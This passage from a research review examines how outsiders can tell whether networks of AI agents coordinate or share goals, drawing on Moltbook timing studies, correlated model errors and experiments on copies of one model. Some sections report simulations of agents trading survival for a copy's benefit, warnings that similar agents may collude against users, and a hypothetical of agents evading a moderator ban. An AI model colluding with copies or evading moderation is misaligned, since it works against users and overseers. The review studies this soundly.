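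Goals are even harder to infer when there is a second mouse. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it thinks the other thinks, and the computation needed for an exact analysis grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Standard measures avoid this problem by assuming that the rest of the world doesn't respond to the agent, but that assumption isn't justified in a network.

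Looking inside the system may not show whether it has a goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. I would not generalise much from this test, since networks can do the same job with very different weights. Arghal and colleagues had more success with the model's internal activity while it worked. They decoded a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves from it.

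The best reply to the objection is that observers can describe a network however they like, but they can't choose how well their descriptions predict what it does in new circumstances. Goals that fit the same months of price data equally well can lead to different forecasts when conditions change. In the voting simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, for instance, the single-agent description predicted well under some voting systems and badly under another, regardless of which description the researchers preferred.

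I think this reply succeeds, but the observer still decides which new circumstances count and how to score the errors, so a claim about a goal is relative to those choices. If two descriptions lead to the same predictions in every circumstance anyone cares about, there may be no fact about which is right, and for most purposes it wouldn't matter. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful, as long as people state the assumptions behind the measures and apply them only where those assumptions are reasonable.

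### What makes the question answerable

An observer who cannot intervene needs some other source of new circumstances. In *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, Manski (2000) blames his field's slow progress partly on attempts to infer interactions from outcomes alone, and calls for experiments and richer data. Several kinds of extra information can distinguish models A, B and C.

Timing can rule out some of these models. If the first agent always posts its price at noon and the second at five past, the second can't be the leader that day, which rules out model C. Model A remains possible, since both agents could have read the same forecast at eleven. Manski cautions that timing helps only if the researcher has the right delay between an action and the response to it. In the studies he reviewed, some researchers assumed that people respond to their contemporaries, others to people a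 few years earlier or to the previous generation, and they typically gave no evidence for the choice. Server logs can reduce this guesswork by recording when an agent fetched a price.

They also record exposure, meaning whether one agent actually saw what another did. Manski complained that researchers never asked whether people observe the groups that supposedly influence them. Suppose that on some days the second agent's request for the first agent's price fails for technical reasons. On those days, the two prices still agree 82 percent of the time in model A, but only 50 percent of the time in model B if the second agent then picks at random. The second agent can also be compared with a near-identical one that never had access to the first agent's price. If both agree with the first agent equally often, the similarity between the agents is enough to explain the agreement.

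Exposure records are especially valuable when the agents are language models. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) identifies an exception to the usual gap between observing a system and intervening on it. For a language model, observation and intervention give the same result if one conditions only on the root variable, which nothing else in the causal model affects. In practice, this should be the text that the model receives. If a log contains the complete text, including the operator's instructions and any search results, the recorded responses therefore show what the model would do if someone gave it that text on purpose. They do not show how the model would respond to messages it never received.

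Recording the hidden cause, the demand forecast, would also help the outsider. Among days with the same forecast, the two prices would be unrelated under model A but would still agree 82 percent of the time under model B.

Outside shocks can serve as experiments. Suppose a fault unrelated to demand keeps the first agent at the low price for 20 days, and the second agent can still see that price. The second agent should price high on about 10 of those days in model A and about 4 in model B. If the days are independent, an outsider who concludes "model B" after six or fewer high days, and "model A" otherwise, will be wrong only about 6 percent of the time under either model. Even a million ordinary days would not have distinguished the two models. To learn about steering, the outsider needs shocks that block a route or change what an outcome is worth, and those are rarer.

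Assumptions have to settle whatever the record still leaves open. Manski recommends starting with what the data imply on their own and then adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see what each contributes. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility.

His approach works well on the two-agent record, where it can bound how often the second agent would price high if someone forced the first to price low every day. The first agent already prices low on half of the days, and on 9 percent of all days it prices low while the second prices high. The record doesn't show what the second would have done on the other half of the days if the first had priced low. The answer must therefore lie between 9 percent, if the second would never have priced high on those days, and 59 percent, if it always would have.

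If we assume that a lower price from the first agent never makes the second more likely to price high, the upper limit falls to 50 percent, because both agents priced high on only 41 percent of all days. If we also assume that the second agent is at least as inclined to price high for its own reasons on days when the first prices high as on other days, the lower limit rises to 18 percent. The range is then 18 to 50 percent, with model B at one end and model A at the other. Getting a single number requires an assumption about the hidden signal, and claiming joint steering also requires one about how competent the agents are.

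## How can human direction be told from the agents' own behaviour?

Every deployed agent has an operator, so before concluding that a network has a goal of its own, researchers need to check whether a person told its agents what to do. The instructions that would settle this are usually private, so outsiders have looked for signs of human involvement in public records, especially in the timing of posts. The best-documented attempt concerns Moltbook, but its evidence supports a weaker conclusion than its author drew.

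### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook opened to outside agents on 28 January 2026. Agents post in topic forums, comment and vote, while humans may only watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model keep notes in files, use tools and act on a schedule.

Within days, agents on Moltbook were debating their own consciousness, declaring humanity obsolete and recruiting for "Crustafarianism", a religion about crustaceans and moulting. Some seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called the activity "the very early stages of the singularity". Fortune (2026) compared it with a 2017 Facebook experiment in which bots drifted away from English during reinforcement learning, but said the behaviour on Moltbook almost certainly had a different explanation.

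The security firm Wiz then found the site's database open to anyone. *Hacking Moltbook*, its report, found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register any number of agents with a simple loop, and a person could post as an agent with a single web request. Until the early hours of 1 February, outsiders could also edit existing posts.

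The ratio of 88 to 1 is less informative than it looks. Every agent has an owner, even if that owner never gives it another instruction. Most registered agents also wrote nothing in the first two weeks. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found only 55,932 that posted or commented in that period. Finding out who directed the writing requires evidence about individual accounts.

### Timing as a fingerprint

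Li looked for evidence of human direction in OpenClaw agents' wake schedule, which the software's developers call a heartbeat. Each time an agent wakes, it reads the site, decides whether to post and goes dormant again. According to Li, Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits. An owner can prompt the agent to post at any time, which disrupts the schedule.

For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between successive posts (their standard deviation divided by their mean), leaving out gaps shorter than a second. Li excluded comments because agents can answer a mention without waiting for the next heartbeat.

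Here is the calculation for two invented accounts with six posts each:

| Account | Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 4.0 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Irregular | 0.5, 1, 12, 0.5, 6 | 4.0 | 4.51 | 1.13 |

For the irregular account, the squared distances from the mean add up to 101.5. Dividing by the number of gaps, five, and taking the square root gives 4.51 hours, and dividing that by the mean of 4 gives 1.13. Li treats accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

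Only 9,838 accounts had enough posts to classify. Of these, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and 29.9 percent fell in between.

One problem is that an agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and, with no human involved, posts with probability p each time. Over a long record, the ratio for its gaps is √(1 − p). If it posts half the time, the ratio is 0.71, and the ratio falls below 0.5 only if it posts more than three-quarters of the time. Many accounts in the middle group could therefore be agents that nobody prompted.

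The schedule is also uncertain. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) quotes Moltbook instructions for agents to check the site every 30 minutes. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found no dominant four-hour rhythm across the platform in its first week, though such a rhythm would be blurred in the combined data if agents started their cycles at different times.

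A score above 1.0 doesn't require a human either. A script that makes five posts, one minute apart, every four hours scores 1.96. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the 100 most active agents still present at the end of a 40-day crawl, and 99 of them were irregular, with typical gaps of under four minutes. One agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The researchers took this as strong evidence of software working in batches, whereas Li takes irregular timing as a sign of human prompting. Irregularity clearly has more than one cause, although the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts.

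People can also disturb an agent's timing without influencing what it writes. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook on a 20-minute schedule. When a session ran into server or platform limits, they restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different pace. Each agent completed about 400 sessions in a week, compared with the 504 an unbroken schedule would have produced.

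An agent that posts on a schedule may still be following human direction, because its owner can write "promote this coin" into its standing instructions. Very fast posting is also limited as evidence of independence. In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Lewis (2026) points to an agent called Dominus that posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody types that fast, but the speed doesn't show what the owner had told Dominus to do.

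### The origins of the viral stories

Li used keywords to find the first post on each of six viral themes, then checked how regularly its author posted. The study also compared how common each theme was before and after Moltbook went offline in early February.

| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall in share of content after the shutdown | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
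| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Too few posts | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Too few posts | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the themes started with a clearly autonomous account, which Li presents as the study's most consequential finding. But only four of the accounts that started themes had posted enough to classify, and only 15.3 percent of classifiable accounts were autonomous. Four classifiable accounts drawn at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

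The first post to use a word also didn't necessarily start a trend. The keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and the first matching post dates from 28 January, when the whole site had 45 posts, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026). Later authors may never have seen that post.

Some of the stories have better evidence of human involvement. Li recounts that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* proposes another check against outside facts, asking whether a post has real causes. For example, if an agent complains that its owner makes it work on a cryptocurrency site, one can check whether it really has that job.

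The phrase "my human" comes from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. Since agents fetch instructions from the site and carry them out, the people who run Moltbook could influence thousands of agents at once without any owner doing anything. An investigator who checks only whether the owner intervened would miss this influence.

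The clearest case of coordination involved four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, or 32 percent of those collected up to 5 February. Nearly all the comments with usable timestamps date from that day. On the 877 posts where at least two of the accounts commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person ran all four with a script. The comments were more varied than a typical account's, which could mean several operators or one operator with a range of templates, but either could produce this coordination without the agents having any goal.

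### Does the shutdown confirm the method?

Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted to test the classification on, so Li validated it mainly by using the shutdown. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for a reported 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concludes that the method identifies human-operated accounts.

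An agent's early return is better evidence that its owner is attentive than that its owner directs its posts. Someone who checks the site every hour will quickly notice that an agent is offline and log it in, but may still let it write every post. The paper also gives inconsistent accounts of who came back first. In one, scheduled agents returned late because their owners had to notice the outage. In the other, scheduled agents needed no manual work and resumed before human operators did, which is meant to explain the high share of regular accounts on 3–6 February.

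The 36.9 percent figure comes from an earlier version of the study, in which Li classified 2,877 of 7,807 accounts as irregular. The final version has more data, requires five posts instead of three, and puts the overall share at 54.8 percent. But it repeats the old comparison unchanged, including the test statistic, and gives no new figure for the early returners.

More seriously, the shutdown itself makes accounts look irregular. An agent that posts exactly every four hours might have twenty ordinary gaps and one of 44 hours because of the shutdown. Its mean gap is then 5.9 hours and the standard deviation 8.5, so it scores 1.44 and counts as human-influenced. Without the shutdown it would score zero. Even an agent that kept to this schedule for the whole fourteen-day study, apart from the shutdown, would score slightly above 1.0.

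Li describes removing gaps of under a second but doesn't describe removing the shutdown. If the shutdown stayed in the data, every account that posted both before and after it would have a long gap in its record, while accounts that left before it or joined after it would not. Early returners would then look more irregular than the average account even if no human had prompted any posts.

The study's figures for shorter periods fit this explanation. When Li recalculated the scores over a few days at a time, 47.9 percent of accounts were autonomous on 3–6 February and 39.3 percent on 7–10 February, compared with 15.3 percent over the full fourteen days. The shutdown may not explain all of the difference, because accounts tend to look steadier over short periods.

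Even the length of the shutdown is unclear. The start and end times in the methods, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are 68 hours apart. But the introduction dates the shutdown to 1 February, and starting a day later would shorten it to 44 hours. The later date also fits better with the timeline from Wiz, which first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 on 31 January. Either way, the shutdown would include 2 February, yet Li counts 101 comments from the four prolific accounts on that day, and Price and colleagues quote a post from it. Unless those dates are wrong, part of the network kept running, and it's unclear which accounts the shutdown affected.

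The fall in viral themes is also weak evidence of human direction. In the earlier version, with data up to 5 February, hostility to humans was 3.05 times less common after the restart than before the breach, and with five more days of data it was 7.22 times less common. If the theme had faded because owners were slow to log in again, it should have recovered as they returned, but it kept getting rarer, as a passing fad would.

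The content of posts doesn't support the timing scores either. In the earlier version, irregular accounts had somewhat more promotional content and more owners with no followers. Li argued that this relationship would not be expected if the scores reflected only random variation in posting. In the final version, which used cruder content measures, the relationship disappeared. The association with content was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the association with ownership was equally weak. Li now interprets this as a sign that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence. That may be true, but one would also expect this result if the timing scores had little to do with human influence.

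A low score is reasonable evidence that an account ran on a schedule, but a high score is poor evidence that a person wrote or prompted its posts. The 54.8 percent figure should therefore not be quoted as the share of human-run accounts.

### Many comments, few conversations

Other researchers examined whether agents on Moltbook were interacting at all. Holtz found that 93.5 percent of comments received no reply in data from the first three and a half days. Zerhoudi and colleagues found in 40 days of data that 85.6 percent of threads with comments contained only direct replies to the original post, and that 91.4 percent of authors never commented in their own threads. Eziz found that the few replies to comments typically arrived within seconds, and that Reddit threads went much deeper than Moltbook threads.

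Reciprocity is the share of links between agents that go both ways, meaning that each agent has commented on the other's writing. Holtz measured 19.7 percent, Zerhoudi and colleagues measured 3.3 percent, and Li measured about 1 percent, as did Price and colleagues. Differences in definitions and time periods explain at least some of the spread. Holtz counted replies to any content, while Price and colleagues had only direct comments on posts, and no more than 100 per post. The studies cite figures of roughly 20 to 70 percent for human networks.

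These results make it unlikely that large numbers of agents were planning together in public threads. They don't rule out coordination among a few agents or by other means, because an agent can read a post and act on it without replying. Wiz also reported that the exposed database held 4,060 private conversations between agents.

Low reciprocity doesn't show who was in charge, either. A person's spam script and an independent agent working through a checklist can both leave unanswered comments. Eziz adds that post ranking, moderator restrictions or batch processing could produce similar patterns. General activity statistics are no more helpful. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* and found that a few accounts and posts attract most of the activity and that attention fades over time, much as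 in human communities.

### An earlier mistake about Wikipedia's bots

Researchers had already faced the problem of unknown purposes with much simpler software. Wikipedia's volunteers run bots that fix links, update templates and remove vandalism. Tsvetkova and colleagues (2017), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, counted how often these bots undid one another's edits between 2001 and 2010. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot undid other bots' edits 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor undid other humans' edits 3 times. The researchers interpreted this as conflict between bots, some of it lasting for years.

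Geiger and Halfaker (2017) re-examined the supposed fights between bots, using the comments that bots leave with their edits and the researchers' own knowledge of what the operators had built the bots to do. They found that most were routine maintenance and only a small number were real conflicts.

Suppose a redirect page sends readers to article A. Editors rename the article to B, and one bot updates the redirect. Later the editors change the name back to A, and a second bot updates the redirect again. The second edit restores the page's earlier text exactly, so a program that compares versions counts it as one bot undoing another's work. But both bots were doing the same job, and the reversal came from the human editors.

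The same mistake could lead an observer to see cooperation where there is none. Several agents that always repair the same page or return to the same price may seem to be defending a shared outcome when each is just following its own operator's routine.

Geiger and Halfaker could correct the error because Wikipedia keeps the necessary records. Bot operators there normally have to describe a bot's task publicly and get approval before running it, and researchers have studied what happened when one bot went offline. Moltbook required no comparable statement of purpose.

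### When a person sets the aim

Human direction and joint steering can both be present. Lewis quotes a Moltbook agent whose owner, by the agent's account, had told it to go and post while he scrolled on his phone. If that is true, a human caused the posting but left the content to the agent. A human could likewise tell a group of agents to post and leave the content to the group.

Suppose one person tells 14 agents to promote a cryptocurrency and gives no further instructions. The agents divide the forums among themselves and arrange for some to ask questions that others answer. When a moderator bans them from one forum, they move to another. This is joint steering under the behavioural definition because the agents adjust to one another and work around obstacles to achieve the goal. The definition doesn't require them to have come up with the goal themselves.

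An investigator therefore has to ask separately who chose the aim and who worked out how to achieve it. Timing does little to answer either question, since the agents could post on the same schedule whether they or their operator devised the plan. Adaptation alone doesn't answer them either. The four prolific Moltbook accounts went from commenting about 12 seconds apart to commenting in near-simultaneous batches. Li attributes the change to their scripts, but the public record doesn't show whether a person rewrote them. The same difficulty arises in markets where managers can override pricing software.

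The speed of the response can help show whether the operator directed it. If the ban takes effect at three in the morning and the agents move to a new forum within 20 minutes, while the operator's logs show no activity, the operator probably didn't direct the move live. But the operator might have prepared for it by listing backup forums in the instructions. To rule that out, the investigator needs the full instructions, any scripts and the agents' messages from before the move. If the operator named only the coin, and one agent suggested the new forum to the others before any of them posted there, then the agents worked out the move themselves.

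## How does shared training produce behaviour that looks coordinated?

Agents can take the same action at the same time even if no operator planned it and no agent suggested it to the others. Many agents run on the same few models, and copies of a model tend to respond to the same input in the same way. Models from different companies learn from overlapping data, so they often respond alike too.

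Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, showed how strongly shared training can align agents' choices. In their simulation, 50 agents running on the same small GPT model chose between two roads each day without exchanging messages. A trip took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, in proportion to the share of agents on the same road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily broadcast named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the broadcast also warned that many drivers might follow this information and crowd that road, about 96 percent of the agents took the road that had been more crowded, and the average trip took 95 minutes.

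This could look to an outsider like an agreement to keep one road empty, and it lasted all 100 days of the longest runs. But it benefited no one, since any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. When the researchers replaced the broadcast with plain travel times on day 31, nearly all the agents moved to the empty road at once. Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split between the roads.

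### How much likeness is more than chance?

Suppose two agents each get 20 percent of cases wrong, and each case has four equally likely wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of cases. When both are wrong, their answers match a quarter of the time, so they give the same wrong answer on 1 percent of cases.

Language models give the same wrong answers far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, against about 13 percent by chance.

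In the two-agent example, a match rate of 60 percent would raise the share of cases with a common wrong answer from 1 to 2.4 percent. This assumes that the agents' errors are independent, but *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to fail on the same questions. The correlation between errors, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions, was 0.40 for different models and 0.68 for separate runs of the same model. With a correlation of 0.40, both agents would be wrong on 0.04 + 0.40 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 10.4 percent of cases and, at the same match rate, share a wrong answer on 6.2 percent. With 0.68, they would share one on 8.9 percent. These figures combine results from different tests, so they are only a rough guide.

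Adding more agents barely helps when their errors are strongly correlated. Begin and colleagues use a formula in which N agents whose errors have correlation ρ count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. When ρ is 0.70, ten agents count as about 1.4 independent agents, and a thousand count as about 1.43. An outsider who sees ten such agents make the same mistake should therefore not treat it as ten independent errors.

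Some of the similarity between models comes from training them towards answers that people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from before and after this step, and found that the error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Having the same developer is a weaker sign of similarity. Kim and colleagues found that, other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often, and that more accurate models agreed more regardless of developer. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. Agents that look unrelated may therefore share most of their training.

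However, some of this overlap would exist without shared training, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose the two agents never err on half of the cases and err 40 percent of the time on the other half. Each is still wrong on 20 percent overall. Even if they err independently on the hard cases, both are wrong on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 percent of all cases, twice the earlier figure of 4 percent.

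Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two question sets from Kim and colleagues, adjusting for question difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' mistakes. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess nearly vanished, because a question that all those models missed counted as hard. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. Similarity is therefore hardest to detect when the models being compared are most alike. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough hidden factor can explain any pattern of agreement, so the result always depends on what the analyst counts as difficulty.

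Correlated errors in forecasting are similarly hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. But forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each error would depend only on what happened.

Tasks with no right answer avoid the issue of difficulty. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

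These scores are less striking than they look, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers with clearly different ideas scored about 0.7, and that 20 to 32 percent of such pairs passed 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't fully explain the similarity. In one obvious case, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80 percent of the answers mentioned a river.

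*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, which neither of the studies above did, using simple requests such as to name a city or a colour. Two people gave the same answer 14 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for two different models and 58 percent for two copies of the same model. This is probably the clearest evidence that models are more alike than people are, at least in their short answers.

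### Separating training from contact

Running copies of the same model separately shows how similarly they behave without any contact. Begin and colleagues tested this with Llama, an open model from Meta. When copies answered quiz questions alone, their errors had a correlation of 0.59. When ten copies bet on the answers in a market where they could see the current price, the correlation was 0.66, so most of it was present without any interaction.

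This comparison is harder to make for a live network, because the isolated copies need the same inputs as the originals. An agent on Moltbook may have read hundreds of posts by other agents. Giving those posts to the isolated copy exposes it to the network's influence, but without them the copy may behave differently because it has less information.

Researchers can instead mix models. If a pattern persists in a network of models from several companies, the quirks of one model can't fully explain it. But different models still share a lot of training. In the road experiment, Claude and Gemini agents also became less likely to follow the tip after the warning, though they didn't settle on one road. Mixing can also weaken real cooperation. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) paired 23 models in several games and found more cooperation between similar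 models. So a pattern that disappears in a mixed network could have come from either a shared habit or real cooperation.

A model update lets researchers compare behaviour before and after the change. If four sellers use the same model and all their prices jump on the day a new version arrives, the model probably affects the price level. Training can change a group's outcome. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, trained copies of a model on messages with different views about climate change, and discussions then settled on opinions closer to the view in the training messages.

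But an update changes a model's skills as well as its habits, so the new version may also be better or worse at coordinating. Operators may also rewrite their instructions in the same week. A pattern that survives the update is also ambiguous, because successive versions share much of their training. Comparing behaviour before and after the update is more informative if some operators update later than others.

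Another approach is to measure each agent's habits alone and check whether they explain what the group does. Brockers and colleagues had pairs of agents discuss twelve topics, from vaccination to pizza. They assigned each agent an opinion between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree) and measured it again after each of five rounds. Leaving out two smaller biases and the fading of each effect over time, their model is

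change in A's opinion = α × (B's opinion − A's opinion) + β × (built-in opinion − A's opinion),

where α is the strength of B's influence and β is the pull of the opinion that A acquired in training.

Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.5 and the built-in opinion is +1. If A starts at −2 and B at +2, A moves up by 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 and B moves down by 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The gap shrinks from 4 to 0.4 in one round, which looks like persuasion, but it would have shrunk to 2 even if A and B had ignored each other (α = 0).

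The researchers could estimate the two effects separately because they had assigned the starting opinions. If both agents start at −2, B does not influence A, so A's move of 1.5 comes entirely from the built-in opinion. The additional 0.8 when B starts at +2 is B's influence. In most of the six models they tested, the built-in opinion had the largest effect and interaction the second largest. The built-in opinion largely matched what the model said when asked alone. An outsider would struggle to repeat this analysis on a live network of copies, because the copies would mostly start near the same built-in opinion, leaving little disagreement from which to estimate influence.

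How agents behave alone can also fail to predict how they will behave in a group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated groups in which randomly paired agents each chose one of two words and earned points only if they matched. Alone, Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Qwen had almost no preference alone, but groups of Qwen agents often developed a strong one. Because agents were rewarded only for matching their current partner, none was trying to get the whole group to use a particular word. A difference between behaviour alone and in a group is therefore evidence that agents influence each other, but not that they share a goal.

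### Is likeness a confounder or a means of coordination?

These comparisons mostly treat similarity as a confounder to remove. Brockers and colleagues want to separate a model's biases from genuine interaction because the biases can mask it. Shalizi and Thomas make the same argument about people, since similar friends would often act alike even without influencing each other. But if copies of a model can coordinate because they are similar, removing the effect of similarity also removes some of the coordination.

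The two agents from the earlier example can get stuck on left, although both would earn more if both chose right. If they are copies of each other and know it, each can reason that the other will make the same choice. Both then switch to right without communicating.

The same reasoning can lead to cooperation even when each agent has an incentive to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each agent receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 3 and its partner 0. An agent receives 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose both plan to cooperate, but one considers defecting and believes that the other will switch too with probability b. It expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b from defecting, which is less than the 2 it would receive if both cooperated when b is above one half.

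Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because an agent's choice is evidence about what a similar agent will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice doesn't affect what the other agent does. For predicting what AI agents will do, it matters more whether they reason this way than whether the reasoning is sound.

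Some theoretical work suggests that agents could cooperate on the basis of their similarity. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that two agents who see only a suitable measure of how different they are can sustain the same cooperative outcomes as agents who can read each other's code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows that idealised agents that predict their own actions can reason about others that run similar algorithms and cooperate in ways that standard agents can't.

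*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected when told their similarity to the other player was 0 percent and always cooperated when told it was 100 percent. Their written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff, not the other player's welfare. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude in this way against users or third parties.

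However, Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the researchers said that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses, and GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Because the researchers supplied the scores, the experiment doesn't show that agents in a real network would detect their similarity or act on it.

Ballestero and colleagues provide better evidence of coordination without contact. They asked copies that never communicated to name a city, a number and so on under three conditions: no reward for matching, a reward for giving the same answer as another agent, and a reward for giving a different one.

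| Subjects | No reward for matching | Reward for the same answer | Reward for different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% agree | 31% | 4% |
| Copies of one model (average of 16 models) | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Copies of DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Copies of Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

Habit alone could explain Gemma's results, since its copies agreed equally often whether or not matching was rewarded, but it can't explain DeepSeek's. Across all the models, the number 1 made up about 6 percent of the numbers chosen when there was no reward for matching and 79 percent when there was. An outsider who ran copies separately in a situation that rewards matching, and attributed all their agreement to habit, would miss such adjustments to the reward.

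The models may simply have picked answers that seemed obvious, rather than relying on being copies. Two people who agree to meet in Paris without naming a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower for the same reason. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy, or a person, had little effect on how often their answers matched. Being alike made it easier to match, but it hindered them when they needed to differ.

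In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested whether AI agents cooperate with copies of themselves because they can predict what those copies will do. In their simulation, an agent had to earn credits to stay running and could give up credits, or its own survival, to benefit another agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to earn 10,000 credits for an agent described as its "continuation", but almost never for one described as its "fork", though the descriptions were otherwise identical. Predictability can't explain the difference, because both agents would be equally predictable.

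Perrault and Wilder then told the models that the scenario would run many times and that success meant a high average score, which should make cooperation with predictable copies more attractive. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more selfish. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for its copies above credits for other agents. They caution that current models' behaviour changes a lot with the framing, so these results may not carry over to other settings.

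They raise the same question about this year's incidents with OpenAI's models, in which most of the agents were copies of one another. The copies might have cooperated because they could guess where the others would look for messages, or because they saw their interests as shared. If they cooperated because their goals coincided, they should stop when one copy's gain becomes another's loss, but if they cared about the group for its own sake, they should continue.

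Whether to remove likeness therefore depends on the question. Researchers should remove it when measuring how much agents influence one another through messages or prices, because likeness produces agreement without influence. To detect joint steering, they should keep it in the comparison and check whether the agreement changes when the stakes do. The DeepSeek copies largely pass this test, but the agents in the road experiment fail it, since they stayed on the crowded road when each could gain by leaving. The evidence that agents coordinate because they can predict their copies still comes from simulations and differs sharply between models, so an outsider should not assume that agents in a live network coordinate this way.

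Replacing one seller's model would be more revealing. Suppose that all four sellers in the small market run the same model and charge about 2.00, and one firm publicly switches to a different model without changing its price. If the others are following a habit, they should keep charging about 2.00. If they keep prices high by threatening to retaliate, they should cut them only after the new model does. If they keep prices high because they expect copies of the same model to choose alike, they may cut them as soon as they learn of the switch.

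## Which statistical tests can be run on recorded behaviour?

Firms rarely switch models at a time that suits a researcher, so outsiders usually have to run statistical tests on records of ordinary behaviour. Most of these tests measure how badly the data fit a model in which agents act independently or compete. A poor fit is evidence against that model, but it is not by itself evidence that the agents are pursuing a goal together, because operators, shared training and copying can also link their actions.

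### Do agents predict more together than separately?

One family of tests checks for information about a group's future that cannot be found in any single member. The basic quantity is mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to specify the result of a fair coin toss.

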